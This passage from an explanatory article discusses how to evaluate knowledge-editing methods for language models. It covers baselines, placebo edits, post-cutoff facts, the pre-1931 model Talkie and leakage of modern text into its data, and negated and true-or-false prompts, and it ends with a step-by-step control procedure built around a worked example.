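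A true fact can also be new to a model if it became true after the model's training data ends. Unlike false facts, these are facts that people want to add. For the part of MQuAKE with real updates, Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were only changes in classification, such as the *Encyclopédie* changing from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The researchers therefore chose six relations where a change usually reflects a real event, such as a new head of government, and built 1,868 cases.

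This design keeps the model's knowledge of linked facts. A model whose data ends in 2021 cannot have learned that Rishi Sunak became prime minister in 2022, but it may know whom he married. If so, after the edit it can combine the two facts to name the prime minister's wife.

The control fails once a model's training data includes the update. Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B out of their comparison of weight-editing methods on these questions because it was newer than GPT-J and had probably seen the new facts. They still used Vicuna on the same questions to test their own method, MeLLo, which keeps edits in a searchable list without changing the weights. Vicuna with MeLLo scored 84.4 per cent with one edited case at a time. The results table has no score for unedited Vicuna on the new answers, so it is unclear how much of that score came from MeLLo.

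The official date of an event can also be misleading, and the date a name or prediction first appeared in print matters more. Onoe and colleagues selected entities that originated between January 2020 and September 2021 so that their models would not have seen them. One of these is Brexit, which took legal effect in January 2020, but newspapers had been writing about it for years.

A model trained only on old text lets the evaluator choose from decades of later facts. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about later people and events, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. The study compared how well seven other language models could write training material, but its results also show why new facts need a baseline.

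Talkie answered 39.1 per cent of the questions correctly before any training on the new facts. The best training material, written by the model Kimi-3, raised this to an average of 60.6 per cent over three runs, a gain of 21.5 points. The score before training was already almost two thirds of the final score. On facts from before its cutoff, Talkie scored only 47.8 per cent. If the two sets are about equally hard, most of the 39.1 per cent probably comes from guessing and ruling out implausible options.

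Some of it may also come from modern text that leaked into the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that a modern document can have the wrong date in its records, and an old book can have a recent introduction. They filtered the text for such cases, but an earlier, smaller version of Talkie still showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version shows knowledge of some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yuan and colleagues used the chat version, which may also have gained modern knowledge because its developers trained it partly on conversations with a current Claude model.

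Scores for each decade would help to locate leaks, since the known ones concern the 1930s and 1940s, but a higher score for those decades would not prove a leak. Levine and colleagues measured how predictable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were for Talkie. The descriptions became less predictable for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. A model may therefore do better on the 1930s just because they resemble the years covered by its training data.

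A second model can help to separate guessing from knowledge. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers also released a model trained on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of training computation, for "controlled comparisons". An evaluator can ask both models the questions before editing. If the modern one scores no higher, the questions don't distinguish a model that could have learned the facts from one that could not.

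A pre-1931 model is less useful for questions about the consequences of an edit. If Maria was born in 1950, Talkie's training data contains nothing about her children, so the evaluator again has to teach the model both facts or choose an older person as Anna's mother.

### Negated questions

If an edit only makes the model more likely to say "Maria" whenever it reads "Anna", the baseline doesn't detect this, because the edit did cause the change. A negated question can detect it.

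Liu and colleagues, who used negated questions to reveal such associations on CounterFact, tested all four combinations of a positive or negated edit with a positive or negated prompt. They made 2,000 edits to each model, 100 at a time. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, edited with MEMIT, produced the object named in the edit (here "English", as Darrieux's mother tongue).

| Edit | Prompt | CounterFact | WikiCounterfact |
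|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is | 81.5% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues correct the success rate by subtracting the second row from the first, which leaves 28.8 points on CounterFact and 71.3 on WikiCounterfact.

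The last row works like a strict placebo, since the edit contains the same names but denies the fact. On CounterFact, the model still gave "English" as her mother tongue 81.5 per cent of the time, 16.7 points below the rate after the real edit. Most of the success rate on the direct question therefore doesn't depend on whether the edit asserts or denies the fact.

This is plausible because these methods change what the model retrieves when it reads the last part of the subject's name, "Darrieux". A language model reads from left to right, so at that point it has not yet reached "is" or "is not". Later layers would have to take the negation into account, and the edit does nothing to make them do so.

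The negated prompts also need a no-edit baseline, which Liu and colleagues don't report. Before the edit, "Her mother tongue is not English" is true, and "English" is a natural way to finish the sentence. If the unedited model already gave that answer 30 per cent of the time, the edit would account for only about 39 of the 69.4 points. Models can also have trouble with negation itself. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models wrongly flagged negated text as false, and that editing 1,000 negated facts into a model with AlphaEdit helped only slightly.

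A true-or-false question avoids the open-ended "is not" prompt. Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. On CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT agreed in 64.6 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in only 37.3 per cent, although both had completed the sentence with the new object more than 93 per cent of the time.

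Those percentages exclude cases where the model answered "true" both before and after the edit, but include cases where it changed from "true" to "false", which count as failures. An ordinary exclusion filter would drop both. The test also needs some false statements, because an edit that makes the model say "true" more often in general will make it accept not only "Anna's mother is Maria" but also the false "Anna's mother is Elena".

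Negated and true-or-false questions do not control for prior knowledge. If the model could already identify Maria as Anna's mother before the edit, it may answer all of them correctly without having learned anything from the edit.

### Combining the controls

| Control | Error it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the no-edit baseline | Credit for the model's earlier score | Changes due to the format or to extra text |
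| Placebo edit | Changes that any similar edit would cause | Word associations, if the placebo uses different names |
| False fact | Prior knowledge of the edited fact | Common guesses, and consequences that are the same for the old and new facts |
| Invented subject | Prior knowledge of anything about the subject | Guesses from the name or the type of question |
| Untrained invented subjects | Credit for answers the edit also spreads to other subjects | Differences in how easy the two sets are to guess |
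| Fact from after the training data | Prior knowledge, without using a falsehood | Leaks and predictable events |
| Negated and false statements | Credit for an edit that only promotes a word | Prior knowledge, and general trouble with negation |

For the question about Anna's sibling, an evaluator can combine most of these controls as follows:

1. Invent Anna and Clara, and choose a real Maria whose only child is Ben. Check with several prompts that the unedited model can name him. Prepare a few hundred cases like this, each with a different answer.
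2. Ask the unedited model for Anna's sibling and for Clara's. Record how often it says "Ben", but don't drop any questions.
3. Make two edited copies of the original model. Give one the real edit, "Anna's mother is Maria", and the other the placebo, "Anna's dentist is Maria".
4. Ask both copies the same questions in the same words, and mark all the answers the same way.
5. Ask the unedited model and both copies whether "Anna's mother is Maria" and "Anna's mother is Elena" are true. Only the copy with the real edit should accept the first statement, and none should accept the second.
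6. Report every score, and subtract the placebo score from the score after the real edit.

Suppose the model names Ben as Anna's sibling in 2 per cent of cases before any edit, 9 per cent after the placebo and 40 per cent after the real edit. The real edit raises the rate by 38 points, but the placebo also raises it by 7, which leaves a difference of 31. If the copy with the real edit also names Ben as Clara's sibling in 12 per cent of cases, the edit has made "Ben" a more common answer for people it doesn't mention. A more cautious estimate of what the model worked out about Anna is 40 − 12 = 28 points.

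To test whether a method can replace an old fact, the evaluator needs to use a real person as Anna and give her a false mother in the edit. The other steps are the same, except that Ben must not be a child of Anna's real mother. The evaluator should also check that the model still knows other facts about Anna, such as her date of birth.
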